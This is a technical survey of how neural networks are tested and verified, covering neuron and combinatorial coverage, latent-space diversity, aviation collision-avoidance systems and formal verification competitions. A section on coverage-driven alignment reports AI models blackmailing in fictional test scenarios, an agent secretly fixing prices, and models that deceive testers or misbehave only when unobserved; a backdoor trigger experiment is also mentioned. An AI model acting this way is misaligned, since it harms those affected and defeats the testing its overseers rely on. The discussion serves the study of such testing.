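Yuan and colleagues tried to evaluate coverage criteria by deciding in advance which test sets should have higher coverage. One set consisted of 1,000 test images altered in the same way as adversarial examples, but without changing the network's answers. They argued that this set should score lower than the original 10,000 images, since it was smaller and caused no new errors. Only NLC ranked the sets this way. They concluded that the other criteria were responding to the alterations rather than faults.

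Kim and colleagues reject the assumed ranking. They argue that coverage and the ability to reveal faults are different properties, and that a few unusual tests can reveal many faults while covering little of the network's normal behavior. They also consider the altered images useful because the alterations bring the images closer to the point where the network changes its answer.

To test this, Kim and colleagues made 101 mutants of a network by inserting training faults. A test set "kills" a mutant if its results distinguish the mutant from the original network. The original images killed 44 mutants and the altered ones killed 46. This difference is small, but it suggests that images can be useful for testing even when they cause no new errors in the original network. The comparison may not match the one they were criticizing, because they describe altering the original test set, not a sample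 of 1,000 images.

Their objection is a good reason not to treat Yuan and colleagues' ranking as established, but it doesn't show that the other criteria predict faults. If harmless alterations can raise coverage as much as harmful ones, a developer can't infer from high coverage that the tests have revealed many errors.

A second ranking, by diversity, rested on Yuan and colleagues' assumption that 10,000 noisy copies made from 100 images were less diverse than 10,000 different images. Kim and colleagues replied that the copies may still produce diverse activations in the network. They measured the difference between the distribution of these activations and that of the full test set, where zero means the two are identical. The difference averaged only 0.00006 for copies of 100 randomly chosen images, compared with 0.011 for copies of images from a single cluster of similar ones.

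Yuan and colleagues seem to have the better argument on this point, because a hundred images can reproduce the average pattern of activations while leaving out every rare case. If one of 10,000 runway photos shows a wet road at dusk, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including it, and adding noise to the other photos won't produce a photo of a wet road.

Kim and colleagues suggest that future studies build a series of test sets, each containing the previous one plus some additional tests, so that nobody can dispute which set is stronger. Because the sets also get larger, researchers would need to compare them with sets that had grown by the same number of ordinary tests.

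### Coverage and the quality of a network

The evidence is poor for another suggestion by Usman and colleagues, that developers could choose between networks by preferring the one with high values on most coverage criteria. According to Guo and colleagues, *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dong and colleagues, 2019) found only a weak correlation between coverage and measures of robustness, which is a network's ability to keep giving the right answer when its input changes slightly. These measures included the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes. Yan and colleagues (2020) found that adding inputs that raise coverage doesn't necessarily make a network more robust, and Zheng and colleagues (2024) found no strong positive correlation between coverage and fairness.

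These results say less about coverage as a measure of tests, since code coverage doesn't measure the quality of a program either.

### Language models

Most of this evidence comes from networks that classify images. Guo and colleagues found that 50 studies used a version of LeNet, 44 used VGG and 41 used ResNet, all of them image classifiers. They say that coverage-guided testing of language models such as the GPT series was largely unexplored up to April 2025. Earlier researchers had tested recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time. The program RNN-Test used coverage to generate inputs for a language model, and its developers measured whether retraining on those inputs improved the model's text predictions.

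Faults are even harder to define for a language model than for an image network. A digit classifier's answer is right or wrong, but a language model's summary of a report can be accurate, misleading or just badly written. Guo and colleagues note that researchers therefore use task-specific measures, such as how closely a generated text matches a reference text.

Holding the size of the test set constant also takes more care for a language model. The model calculates new activations for every token (a word or part of a word), so ten long prompts can cover many more neurons than ten short ones. A fair comparison would have to use the same number of tokens.

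Developers could measure coverage of features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. People can often describe what a feature responds to, such as mentions of airports, so an uncovered feature could suggest a subject for a new test. But the developer chooses the dictionary's size, which can change the coverage percentage without any change to the language model. A feature that was active in one test may also contribute to unwanted behavior in another. Like neuron coverage, feature coverage would therefore need evidence that, among test sets of equal size, those with higher coverage reveal more faults.

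### Coverage as a stopping rule

Using neuron coverage to generate tests requires less evidence than using it to compare test sets. To guide test generation, coverage only has to lead to some useful inputs, and people can check each one. A poor guide wastes time but doesn't make a network look safer than it is. The experiments give this use some support, although adversarial methods often find more errors. To compare test sets, coverage has to rank them correctly, and the results on that are mixed even when the sets are the same size.

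A stopping rule needs a coverage percentage that shows the testing is sufficient, and neuron coverage clearly doesn't provide one. In Usman and colleagues' first experiment, 800 images of a single digit achieved 100% neuron coverage with a threshold of zero. A tester who stopped at full coverage could approve the network without showing it the other nine digits.

Other criteria, by contrast, may be too hard to satisfy. In the same experiment, sign-sign coverage was 0% for every test set, including the one with all ten digits, so a tester who waited for full coverage might never stop.

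A developer could choose a target in between, but published results give little help in choosing one. Ma and colleagues measured boundary coverage of 43.3% on LeNet-1 with the standard 10,000 test images, while Usman and colleagues measured 0.87% on a network of the same design with the same images. Different weights or different ways of counting neurons might explain the gap. A certifier who required 40% coverage would have accepted the test images in the first study but rejected them in the second.

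## Coverage of inputs and operating conditions

Counting how many of the ten digits appear in a test set is a much simpler check than neuron coverage. It would have shown that the test set of 800 images of a single digit was inadequate, with a score of 10%.

These measures are extensional because they use only the test inputs. They show which situations the tests include, but somebody still has to check the network's answers.

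Digits are easy to cover because there are only ten. The runway network will receive images of more kinds of scene than anyone could list, so testers have to divide the possible inputs into groups and decide how many groups to test.

### Combinations of attributes

Suppose the developers of the runway network describe every image by four attributes with three values each: time (day, dusk, night), weather (clear, rain, snow), distance (near, middle, far) and blur (none, slight, heavy). There are 3⁴ = 81 full combinations. Three images can include every value once, but then dusk might appear only with rain, and night only with snow.

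Combinatorial coverage is a compromise between these extremes. It is the share of all combinations of t attribute values that appear in at least one test, where the tester chooses t. With t = 2, there are six ways to choose two of the four attributes and nine combinations of values for each, which makes 54 pairs. One image contains six pairs, so covering all 54 takes at least nine images. These nine do it:

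| Image | Time | Weather | Distance | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | day | clear | near | none |
| 2 | day | rain | middle | slight |
| 3 | day | snow | far | heavy |
| 4 | dusk | clear | middle | heavy |
| 5 | dusk | rain | far | none |
| 6 | dusk | snow | near | slight |
| 7 | night | clear | far | slight |
| 8 | night | rain | near | heavy |
| 9 | night | snow | middle | none |

The reduction grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with five values each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 full combinations but only 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs. Each image contains 45 pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 images. The exact minimum is higher, but a few dozen images are enough.

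Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed this approach for conventional software, and Lanus, Cody and colleagues applied it to machine learning data sets. It can also compare two data sets. Suppose the training images contain 40 of the 54 pairs, and images from the airport where the aircraft will fly contain 30 pairs, six of which are not in the training images. Then the training data lacks 20% of the pairs the network will encounter in service, which is a useful warning even before anyone runs the network.

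Testing only pairs of attribute values is reasonable if most faults depend on only one or two attributes. NIST's studies of failures in conventional software found roughly this pattern. Few failures required more than three particular values, and none required more than six. *Software Testing for Machine Learning* (2022) argues against testing only pairs, on the grounds that interactions in real systems typically involve many more inputs.

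The nine images cover every pair of values but only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three. A network that fails only at dusk, in rain and with heavy blur can therefore pass on all nine, because the one image of rain at dusk has no blur. It is also doubtful whether NIST's findings apply to neural networks, because a decision in a program usually involves a few variables, while a single neuron may add up contributions from the whole image.

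### Projections and weights

Cheng and colleagues proposed a version of this measure in which some conditions can count for more than others. Developers give each value a weight, and the number of images that a combination needs is the product of the weights of its values. The tester then considers every choice of k attributes, ignores the rest, and calculates

k-projection coverage = (sum of images counted in each combination) / (sum of images required in each combination)

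Images beyond the required number don't count, so a thousand photos of clear days can't make up for a lack of snow.

One of their examples has six data points, which could be six runway photos described by weather, time of day and distance to the runway. Three show a clear night with the runway far away, two show rain at dusk with the runway at middle distance, and one shows snow by day with the runway near. Every value has a weight of 2.

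| k | Images required per combination | Images counted | Images required in total | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 15 | 18 | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 108 | 17% |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 216 | 3% |

For k = 1, only two of the three night photos count toward "night", so each attribute contributes 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 out of 6. The same six photos can seem nearly sufficient or far too few depending on k, so a coverage percentage means little unless the developer also reports k and the weights.

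For any fixed k, the number of images needed grows much more slowly with the number of attributes than it does for full combinations. Cheng and colleagues calculate that 20 attributes with three values have 3,486,784,401 full combinations but only 1,710 pairs. (They give 10,260 combinations of three values, but 1,140 × 27 is 30,780.)

Developers can also write rules that exclude impossible scenes. Counting the full combinations that satisfy those rules can be extremely hard, but with k fixed at 2 or 3, a program only has to check whether each of a manageable number of small combinations is possible.

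Cheng and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of additional scenes that fills the gaps is NP-complete for k = 3, so no known method is fast in every case. Their prototype uses an optimization program to propose new scenes for a system that detects the car ahead, and then synthesizes images to match.

### Features learned from images

All of this requires people to choose the attributes and label the images. *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems* (Byun, 2022) and *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models* (Dola, 2023) instead use a separate network to learn the attributes from the training data.

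The separate network is a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation of the image from them. Training also pushes the numbers toward a standard normal distribution. Each number is a coordinate in a space called the latent space. If training goes well, changing one coordinate alters a recognizable feature of the rebuilt image, such as the slant of a handwritten digit, though many coordinates have no obvious meaning.

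Dola's measure, input distribution coverage, has six steps:

1. A detector removes test images that don't resemble the training data.
2. The encoder turns each remaining image into its latent coordinates.
3. The tester removes images whose coordinates lie outside a region that contains a chosen share of the distribution, such as 95%, or 99.999% for a critical system.
4. The tester drops coordinates that hardly change from one image to another, because they carry no information.
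5. The tester divides each remaining coordinate into intervals of equal probability. For four intervals, the cuts are at −0.67, 0 and 0.67.
6. Coverage is the share of possible combinations of t intervals that the images reach.

With eight useful coordinates, 20 intervals and t = 3, there are up to 56 × 8,000 = 448,000 combinations. One image contains 56 of them, so full coverage can take 8,000 images or more. Dola also wrote a program that chooses uncovered combinations and uses the decoder to turn them into new test images.

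Byun's measure, Manifold Combination Coverage, also divides up the latent space of a VAE. Byun's reason for measuring coverage this way is that developers don't have to repeat the measurement every time they retrain the network. Retraining happens many times and can change the network's internal structure completely, so they have to measure neuron coverage again each time. Latent-space coverage changes only when the test set or the VAE does.

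Both measures depend on the structure of the VAE, not on that of the network under test. Suppose two images have latent coordinates (0.9, 0.1) and (0.9, −0.1), and the tester divides each coordinate at zero. The images fall into two of the four cells. Another VAE might represent the images equally well with its axes turned by 45 degrees, giving them coordinates of about (0.57, 0.71) and (0.71, 0.57). Both images are then in the same cell, so coverage falls from 50% to 25% although the images and the network are unchanged.

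Dola tried several kinds of VAE and found that the choice made little difference to how well the measure detects variety in the tests. This is reassuring for a tester who wants to compare two test sets with the same VAE, but less helpful to a certifier who has to compare percentages from two developers.

### Diversity of a test set

A tester can also measure how much the test images differ from one another, without dividing anything into cells. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tried three such measures in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, and geometric diversity was the most successful.

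They first run each image through VGG-16, an existing network for classifying photos, and record the activations in one of its later layers as the image's features. If V is a table with one row of features per image, then

geometric diversity = det(V Vᵀ)

This determinant is the square of the volume of the box-like shape whose edges are the rows of V. For two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), the shape is a square and the diversity is 1. For (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the shape is a thin parallelogram and the diversity is 0.01. If two images have identical features, the diversity is 0.

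Testers cannot use this measure to decide when to stop, because it has no maximum and adding a test can lower it. For example, two images with features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a diversity of 1, but adding a third with features (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) reduces it to 0.01. The measure therefore violates Weyuker's monotonicity axiom, and testers should use it only to compare test sets of the same size.

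### Comparison with neuron criteria

Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared diversity with neuron criteria on unaltered images. Many similar mistakes may have one cause, so they grouped all the images a network misclassified by their VGG-16 features, the correct answer and the network's answer, and counted each group as one fault. A small network that classifies photos of animals and vehicles made 1,707 mistakes on its test images, from which they identified 187 faults.

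To check whether these groups were meaningful, they retrained two networks on 85% of the images in one group. On average, the retrained networks got 67% and 69% of that group's remaining images right, compared with 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. The groups are far from perfect but seem to reflect partly separate problems.

The main experiment used six combinations of network and data set. For each combination, Aghababaeyan and colleagues drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, and checked whether sets that scored higher on a measure revealed more faults. This made 30 comparisons for each measure.

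| Measure | Comparisons with a significant positive correlation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the features | 10 |
| Multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage, based on likelihood | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Surprise coverage, based on distance | 0 |

Chance would produce about one significant positive result in 30, so most of the neuron criteria did little better than chance. Geometric diversity clearly did better, but the relationship was weak, with correlations from 0.25 to 0.39 on four of the six combinations, where 1 would be a perfect match. Even at 0.39, diversity accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how the test sets rank by faults.

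The comparison may also favor diversity, because the same VGG-16 features are used to measure both a test set's diversity and the number of faults it contains. A set whose images are spread widely in those features will probably have widely spread mistakes too. Aghababaeyan and colleagues grouped all the test images, not just the mistakes, and found that sets that reached more of these groups did not reveal more faults. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it. Grouping the mistakes by the features of a different network would be a better check.

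In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of images that the network got wrong. Diverse tests may therefore reveal more kinds of mistake but not more mistakes, which is arguably what a tester wants. The networks had many faults to find, since the two that read handwritten digits got 12% and 15% of the test images wrong. It is unclear whether diversity would still help with a network that is nearly ready for certification and has only a few rare faults left.

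The evidence for latent-space coverage supports the same conclusion. Dola reports that input distribution coverage rises with the number of images that reveal faults and responds more to variety in the tests than neuron criteria do. Dola also found that programs that alter individual pixels often produce invalid images, which waste testing time and inflate neuron coverage. Byun found that tests chosen by latent-space coverage were about as effective as tests chosen by criteria based on the network's internals, and that latent-space coverage took much less computation to measure. Because those criteria have a poor record, Byun's result is better evidence that latent-space coverage saves computation than that it helps find faults.

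### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

EASA expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD), and Stefani and colleagues worked out what this could mean for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has only five inputs, so dividing up the whole domain looks feasible:

| Input | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
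| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet per minute | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 seconds | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine possibilities | 9 |

Multiplying the intervals gives 55,296,000 cells. Stefani and colleagues reduced this to 192,000 by ignoring the previous advice and the other aircraft's vertical speed, which was constant in their scenarios. They then removed cells in which they considered a collision out of reach. The aircraft can change altitude by at most 3,200 feet per minute, and they count anything within 100 feet as a near collision. With t seconds left, the other aircraft therefore matters only if its relative altitude is at most

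100 + (3,200/60) × t feet

This is about 633 feet at ten seconds and reaches the full 1,500 feet after about 26 seconds. They also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

Their existing scenarios contained 1.97 million data points but reached only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%. The same number of points spread evenly at random over the 192,000 cells would have missed only a few, so the scenarios had enough points but concentrated them in too few cells. Stefani and colleagues explain that nobody had designed the scenarios for coverage. The analysis also lists the missing cells, and a simulator can turn each into a new test.

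They state that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but this is doubtful. If one aircraft is below the other and descending, the two are moving apart, and the encounter is harmless unless the system wrongly tells the lower aircraft's pilot to climb. Such advice would be a very dangerous unintended function, and the reduced domain contains no test for it. The aircraft's motion shows where a collision is likely if the system does nothing, but testers also need to know what the system does where it should give no advice.

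Ignoring the previous advice causes a similar problem. If the network makes a mistake only when the previous advice was to descend, a test with different previous advice may still mark the relevant cell as covered. Including the previous advice would multiply the number of cells by nine.

### Objections and replies

The choice of attributes is the most serious difficulty. Complete ODD coverage can miss a wet road that looks like a runway if nobody listed wet roads. The choice also affects how hard complete coverage is to reach. If the developers of the runway network allow only two values for each attribute, such as "day" and "not day", there are 24 pairs instead of 54, and five images can cover them. Stefani and colleagues suggest merging related attributes, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, to keep the number of cells manageable. They recommend checking that this doesn't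 hide an important difference, but developers who want a higher percentage have an incentive to check less carefully.

Reviewers can at least check a list of attributes for omissions. A pilot can read it and ask about wet roads, whereas nobody can read a list of neurons and notice what is missing. A gap also has a clear meaning, such as "no snow at night", so the tester knows what to photograph. This is a real advantage over neuron coverage, but someone still has to think of a missing condition, such as wet roads, before the aircraft encounters it.

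Learned attributes remove the need for a list, but they miss whatever the training data lacks. If the training images include no wet roads at dusk, nothing trains the VAE to represent them. Its encoder may place such an image among the runways, or the detector may remove it as unfamiliar. *TEASMA* (2023), a study of how to judge test sets for neural networks, describes excluding unfamiliar images as an advantage of Dola's measure because it makes coverage more accurate. That is right for meaningless images that no camera could record, but a camera will eventually record a wet road at dusk, and a network that has never seen one is especially likely to get it wrong.

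Testing each cell once is enough only if the network behaves similarly throughout the cell. A VerticalCAS cell spans 30 feet, 200 feet per minute and one second, and the network may change its advice within it. Stefani and colleagues accept that covering a cell does not show that the network behaves correctly there.

Running more tests in each cell reduces the chance of missing an error, but slowly. If the network is wrong in 1% of a cell, a single random test misses the error 99% of the time, and about 300 tests are needed to reduce that chance to 5%. Testing all 76,416 cells this way would take about 23 million tests. That is feasible if a simulator only has to produce a few numbers for each test, but impractical if each test needs a photograph of a runway. A proof that applies to every input in a cell would avoid the need for sampling.

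Finally, attribute coverage does not account for triggers that no attribute describes, such as the white square in Usman and colleagues' backdoor experiment. A test set can include every digit in every slant and thickness without including the square. Adding the square to half of the images changes neither their attributes nor the coverage, whereas some of the neuron criteria did respond to the square.

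A tester can randomly vary everything that is not on the list, which gives unlisted triggers a chance to appear. This works well for common triggers, such as dirt on the lens. But random variation is very unlikely to produce a particular white square, and an attacker who plants a backdoor will choose a trigger that ordinary tests don't contain.

### Coverage-driven alignment

Some engineers want to apply these methods to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Yoav Hollander proposes this in Foretellix's *Coverage-Driven Alignment* (2026). He is chief technology officer of Foretellix, which makes tools for testing automated vehicles. In the company's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), he says he helped originate coverage-driven verification, in which testers define a map of conditions, generate random scenarios, check the results, and direct further tests at the gaps.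 This method became the standard way to check computer chips, and developers of automated vehicles now use it widely.

Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. The proposal builds on Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which describes training to prevent misconduct such as the blackmail models had committed in fictional test scenarios. According to Hollander, Anthropic found that examples of good behavior barely helped, while documents and stories explaining the principles behind it cut misconduct to less than a third. He suggests using a coverage map to decide which stories to write and which situations to test.

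The attributes on such a map might include the agent's role and what tempts it to misbehave. Testers would begin with pairs of values and vary everything else at random. Hollander illustrates this with invented results:

| Temptation | Agent's role | Coverage | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | chief executive | 23% | 0.5% |
| Self-preservation | assistant | 100% | 1.1% |
| Reputation | researcher | 95% | 5.2% |

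Here coverage is the share of planned tests that have been run. The first row has the lowest failure rate but also the weakest evidence. If the testers planned 1,000 tests, they have run 230 and seen about one failure, which is compatible with a true failure rate above 2%.

When a test reveals a failure, such as an agent secretly agreeing on prices with a competitor, testers would try many variations of the scenario to find out how far the problem extends. They would then look for the cause. Perhaps the map already included this situation but the training covered it too thinly, or perhaps nobody had thought of price fixing, in which case they would add it to the map. Software teams resolve a coverage gap in a similar way, by looking for a missing test or a missing requirement. But a line of code that never ran points the team to the missing requirement, while testers using Hollander's map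 get no sign of a missing situation until an agent misbehaves in a test and a checker detects it.

Foretellix describes the proposal as "a methodology import argument, not a result" in the version for the Effective Altruism Forum. Foretellix's later post, *V&V takes on "Pacing the frontier"* (2026), also presents its recommendations as reasoning by analogy. Hollander considers the number of attributes perhaps the hardest problem. An agent that can run any kind of business has no fixed list of operating conditions, and testing each kind separately may be too much work. The checks are also hard to write, because rules for good conduct have exceptions and are often a matter of degree.

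One reader objected that coverage adds little if developers rely on giving a model good character, since experience doesn't make human executives more ethical. Hollander replied that the tests are meant to find where the character training worked and where it silently failed. This seems right, and it applies to any training method whose effects nobody can determine by inspecting the network.

Hollander concedes most about models that deliberately deceive their testers. Failure rates are useful when failures are accidental, but much less useful when an adversary can pick the worst case every time. He proposes randomizing test details so that the model can't distinguish a test from real use, and expects this to become an arms race. If a model misbehaves only when it is sure that nobody is testing it, no test can include that trigger, however detailed the coverage map. He also recommends monitoring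 models in real use, which could reveal such behavior, but only after it has begun.

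## Proof over a whole region of inputs

A test reveals a hidden trigger only if the tester happens to include it, but a proof can rule out every trigger in a region of inputs. Formal verification of a neural network starts with a stated region, such as all inputs between certain limits, and a property that the output should have there. A program called a verifier then analyzes the network's weights and either proves that no input in the region violates the property, finds one that does, or runs out of time.

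A successful proof is the strongest form of extensional coverage, because it applies to every input in the region and also establishes a property of the outputs. Whether the property holds depends only on the function the network computes, but how hard it is to prove also depends on how the network computes that function.

### Interval bounds and case splitting

The small network from the beginning has two ReLU neurons and an output:

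- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂ − 1)
- y = 3h₁ − 2h₂ + 0.5

Suppose each input can be anything from 1 to 2, and a negative output would be dangerous. Interval bounds carry the lowest and highest possible values through the network:

1. The first neuron's sum is at least 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and at most 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, so h₁ is between 1 and 3.
2. The second neuron's sum is at least −2 + 2 − 1 = −1 and at most −1 + 4 − 1 = 2, so h₂ is between 0 and 2.
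3. The output is therefore at least 3·1 − 2·2 + 0.5 = −0.5 and at most 3·3 − 2·0 + 0.5 = 9.5.

No input in the region can take the output outside these bounds, but they are too loose to prove that the output is never negative. The lower bound combines h₁ = 1, which requires x₂ to be 1, with h₂ = 2, which requires x₂ to be 2. Interval bounds do not account for both neurons receiving the same inputs. The output actually ranges from 2.5 to 8.

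Splitting the problem into cases tightens the bounds. The first neuron is stable, meaning that it never switches between active and inactive in this region, so only the second needs two cases:

- If the second neuron is inactive, y = 3h₁ + 0.5, which is between 3.5 and 9.5.
- If it is active, both neurons pass on their sums unchanged, so y = 5x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, which is between 2.5 and 8.5.

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the output is never below 2.5, which proves the property. The upper bound is still loose because the first case allows x₂ to be 2, although the second neuron is inactive only when 2x₂ is at most x₁ + 1. Adding the matching inequality to each case lowers the upper bound to 8, which is exact. For larger networks, these bounds are computed with linear programming, a standard method for finding the largest or smallest value under such inequalities.

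A verifier can also split the region. If it cuts the range of x₂ at 1.5, plain interval bounds give an output of at least 1.5 in the lower half and at least 1 in the upper half, which proves the property. Splitting works well with two inputs, but cutting every input of a small color image in half would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

Splitting on neurons can also produce too many cases to check, because n neurons can require up to 2ⁿ. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that linear programming easily handles everything in a network except the activation functions, whose either-or choices make the search grow exponentially. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so every known method is slow on some networks.

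### Linear pieces and activation patterns

In both cases above, the network reduces to a single linear formula. Every ReLU network consists of linear pieces joined at their edges, so a tester might try to cover the pieces. If the network has two inputs, a tester can work out a piece's formula from three tests on that piece that do not lie on one line. That is far more than a tester can learn about an ODD cell from a single test.

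The pieces belong to the function, but the patterns of active and inactive neurons belong to the implementation. Katz and colleagues give the example of a network with one input and two ReLU neurons whose output always equals its input:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The function is one straight line, so it has one piece, but the network has one activation pattern for positive inputs and another for negative ones. Adding two copies of ReLU(x − 1) with outgoing weights of 1 and −1, which cancel out, creates a new pattern for inputs above 1 without changing the function. Covering pieces is therefore an extensional criterion, while covering patterns depends on the network's structure, just as path coverage depends on the structure of code.

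Neither is practical for a network of useful size. The collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues studied have only five inputs and 300 ReLU neurons, in six layers of 50. The first layer can divide the five-dimensional input space into at most 2,369,936 regions, and each later layer can divide every region into at most that many again, so the limit for six layers is about 10³⁸ regions. Many patterns may never occur, and neighboring ones may share a formula, but a tester would have to work through them to find out.

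Verifiers avoid most of this work. If the bounds for a large region already satisfy the property, the verifier doesn't need to check the region's pieces separately.

### ACAS Xu

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that gives turning advice to unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together took up less than 3 MB. Each network takes the distance between two aircraft, along with their directions and speeds, and scores five kinds of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The system then gives the advice with the lowest score.

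Earlier certification work had used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out a mistake between the simulated points. Reluplex instead searched for any input that violated one of ten properties. It temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistency, and splits on the neuron only after five repairs. Splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle all the others.

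| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | proved on 41 networks, no answer on 4 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score | proved on 1 network, counterexamples on 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | both proved on 42 networks |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved on 1 network |
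| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | no answer on 1 network |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" again | counterexample on 1 network |

Reluplex proved the other three properties, each on one network.

The proofs about an intruder directly ahead provide evidence that neuron coverage could not. If training had caused one of those networks to output "clear of conflict" in that situation for some rare combination of speeds and angles, the proof would have failed, even if nobody had thought of that combination.

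The 35 counterexamples are harder to interpret. Katz and colleagues report that this behavior was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice. On this view, the property was wrong rather than the networks. That may well be right, but a developer needs a better reason to drop a property than the network's failure to satisfy it. The last counterexample in the table revealed a real fault. The network's advice differed from that of the original lookup table, as simulations had also suggested, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

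Checking the first property took about 110 hours for the 41 networks, an average of 2.7 hours each. Katz and colleagues say they could not guarantee soundness because Reluplex rounded its calculations.

### The verification competitions

Verifiers have improved greatly since then. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared them since 2020 on sets of instances, each consisting of a network, a property over a region, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven tools, with α,β-CROWN in first place. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that it won again, against twelve others. Like the example above, α,β-CROWN calculates bounds and splits into cases when they are too loose, but its bounds are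 much tighter and it uses a graphics processor to compute them.

These are some of its results from 2026:

| Networks | Instances | Proved | Counterexamples | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collins, remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| VGG-16, a photo classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
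| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifiers trained to make proofs easier | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the 116-second limit. The French tool PyRAT solved each of the first 45 instances in less than three seconds. These instances appear to check the property that took Reluplex 2.7 hours per network. Faster computers explain some of the speedup, but certainly not all of it.

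Across the regular benchmarks, the winner, α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of 3,373 instances (94%). That rate doesn't estimate how often verification would succeed in practice, because the people who propose benchmarks choose the regions and sometimes remove easy instances. Network size is also a poor guide to difficulty. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 weights, yet α,β-CROWN failed to answer 77 of their instances, while some instances for the much larger VGG-16 change only one pixel.

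Training a network with verification in mind makes it easier to verify but less accurate. One classifier in the sixth row of the table gave the right answer for 83.5% of its test pictures, but the verifier could prove for only 66.0% of them that small changes would not alter the answer. A version trained to withstand changes four times as large gave the right answer for only 57.2%.

Eight of the thirteen verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One tool, ACT, claimed to have proved all 200 vision transformer properties, far more than the winner did. The claim may be correct, but the benchmark's designers had removed pictures for which they could find counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to detect. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The runner-up, Vibecheck, gave none, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write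 it in two months. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that other software can check. A certifier would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also doesn't quite describe a network running on a real computer. If the lowest possible output is 0.0000001, rounding could make it negative. The organizers found that whether a counterexample very close to the limit is valid can depend on which software runs the network. DO-333, which lets developers replace some testing with proof, still requires tests on the target computer for similar reasons.

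One benchmark tests how much a network's implementation affects verification. It uses a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has fewer stable neurons, making the same property harder to prove. In 2026 the two best tools solved all 120 instances, a mixture of original and rewritten versions, but PyRAT solved 78%. Whether a developer can prove a property may therefore depend on how the network is written, even though the property's truth depends only on the function the network computes.

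### Aviation and the size of the regions

Collins Aerospace contributed the networks that estimate the remaining life of parts, and describes assessing correctness and robustness as crucial to showing that a network has no unintended functionality. It cites a report it wrote with EASA in April 2023, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. Its benchmark has three kinds of property:

- robustness: small changes to a few inputs change the estimate only a little
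- monotonicity: shifting certain inputs in one direction moves the estimate in the expected direction
- if-then: inputs in a stated range give an estimate in a stated range

Seven tools solved all 62 instances, so verification is feasible for networks of this kind. But the networks have 400 to 800 inputs, and the robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 of them, starting from one recorded flight situation. Any number of such proofs would leave nearly all of the input space uncovered. The if-then properties are closer to ordinary requirements because they don't depend on a recorded example.

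The camera benchmark's proofs cover an even smaller region, in which the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimeter or turns by 0.00025 degrees. EASA's view that formal methods are limited to small neighborhoods of inputs still fits most results for images.

Even a complete set of proofs about the ACAS Xu networks would not show that the aircraft avoid each other, because that also depends on how the aircraft respond and what advice comes next. Sasaki et al. (2026) distinguish VNN-COMP, a competition on verifying networks by themselves, from ARCH-COMP, a companion competition on verifying networks inside the systems they control.

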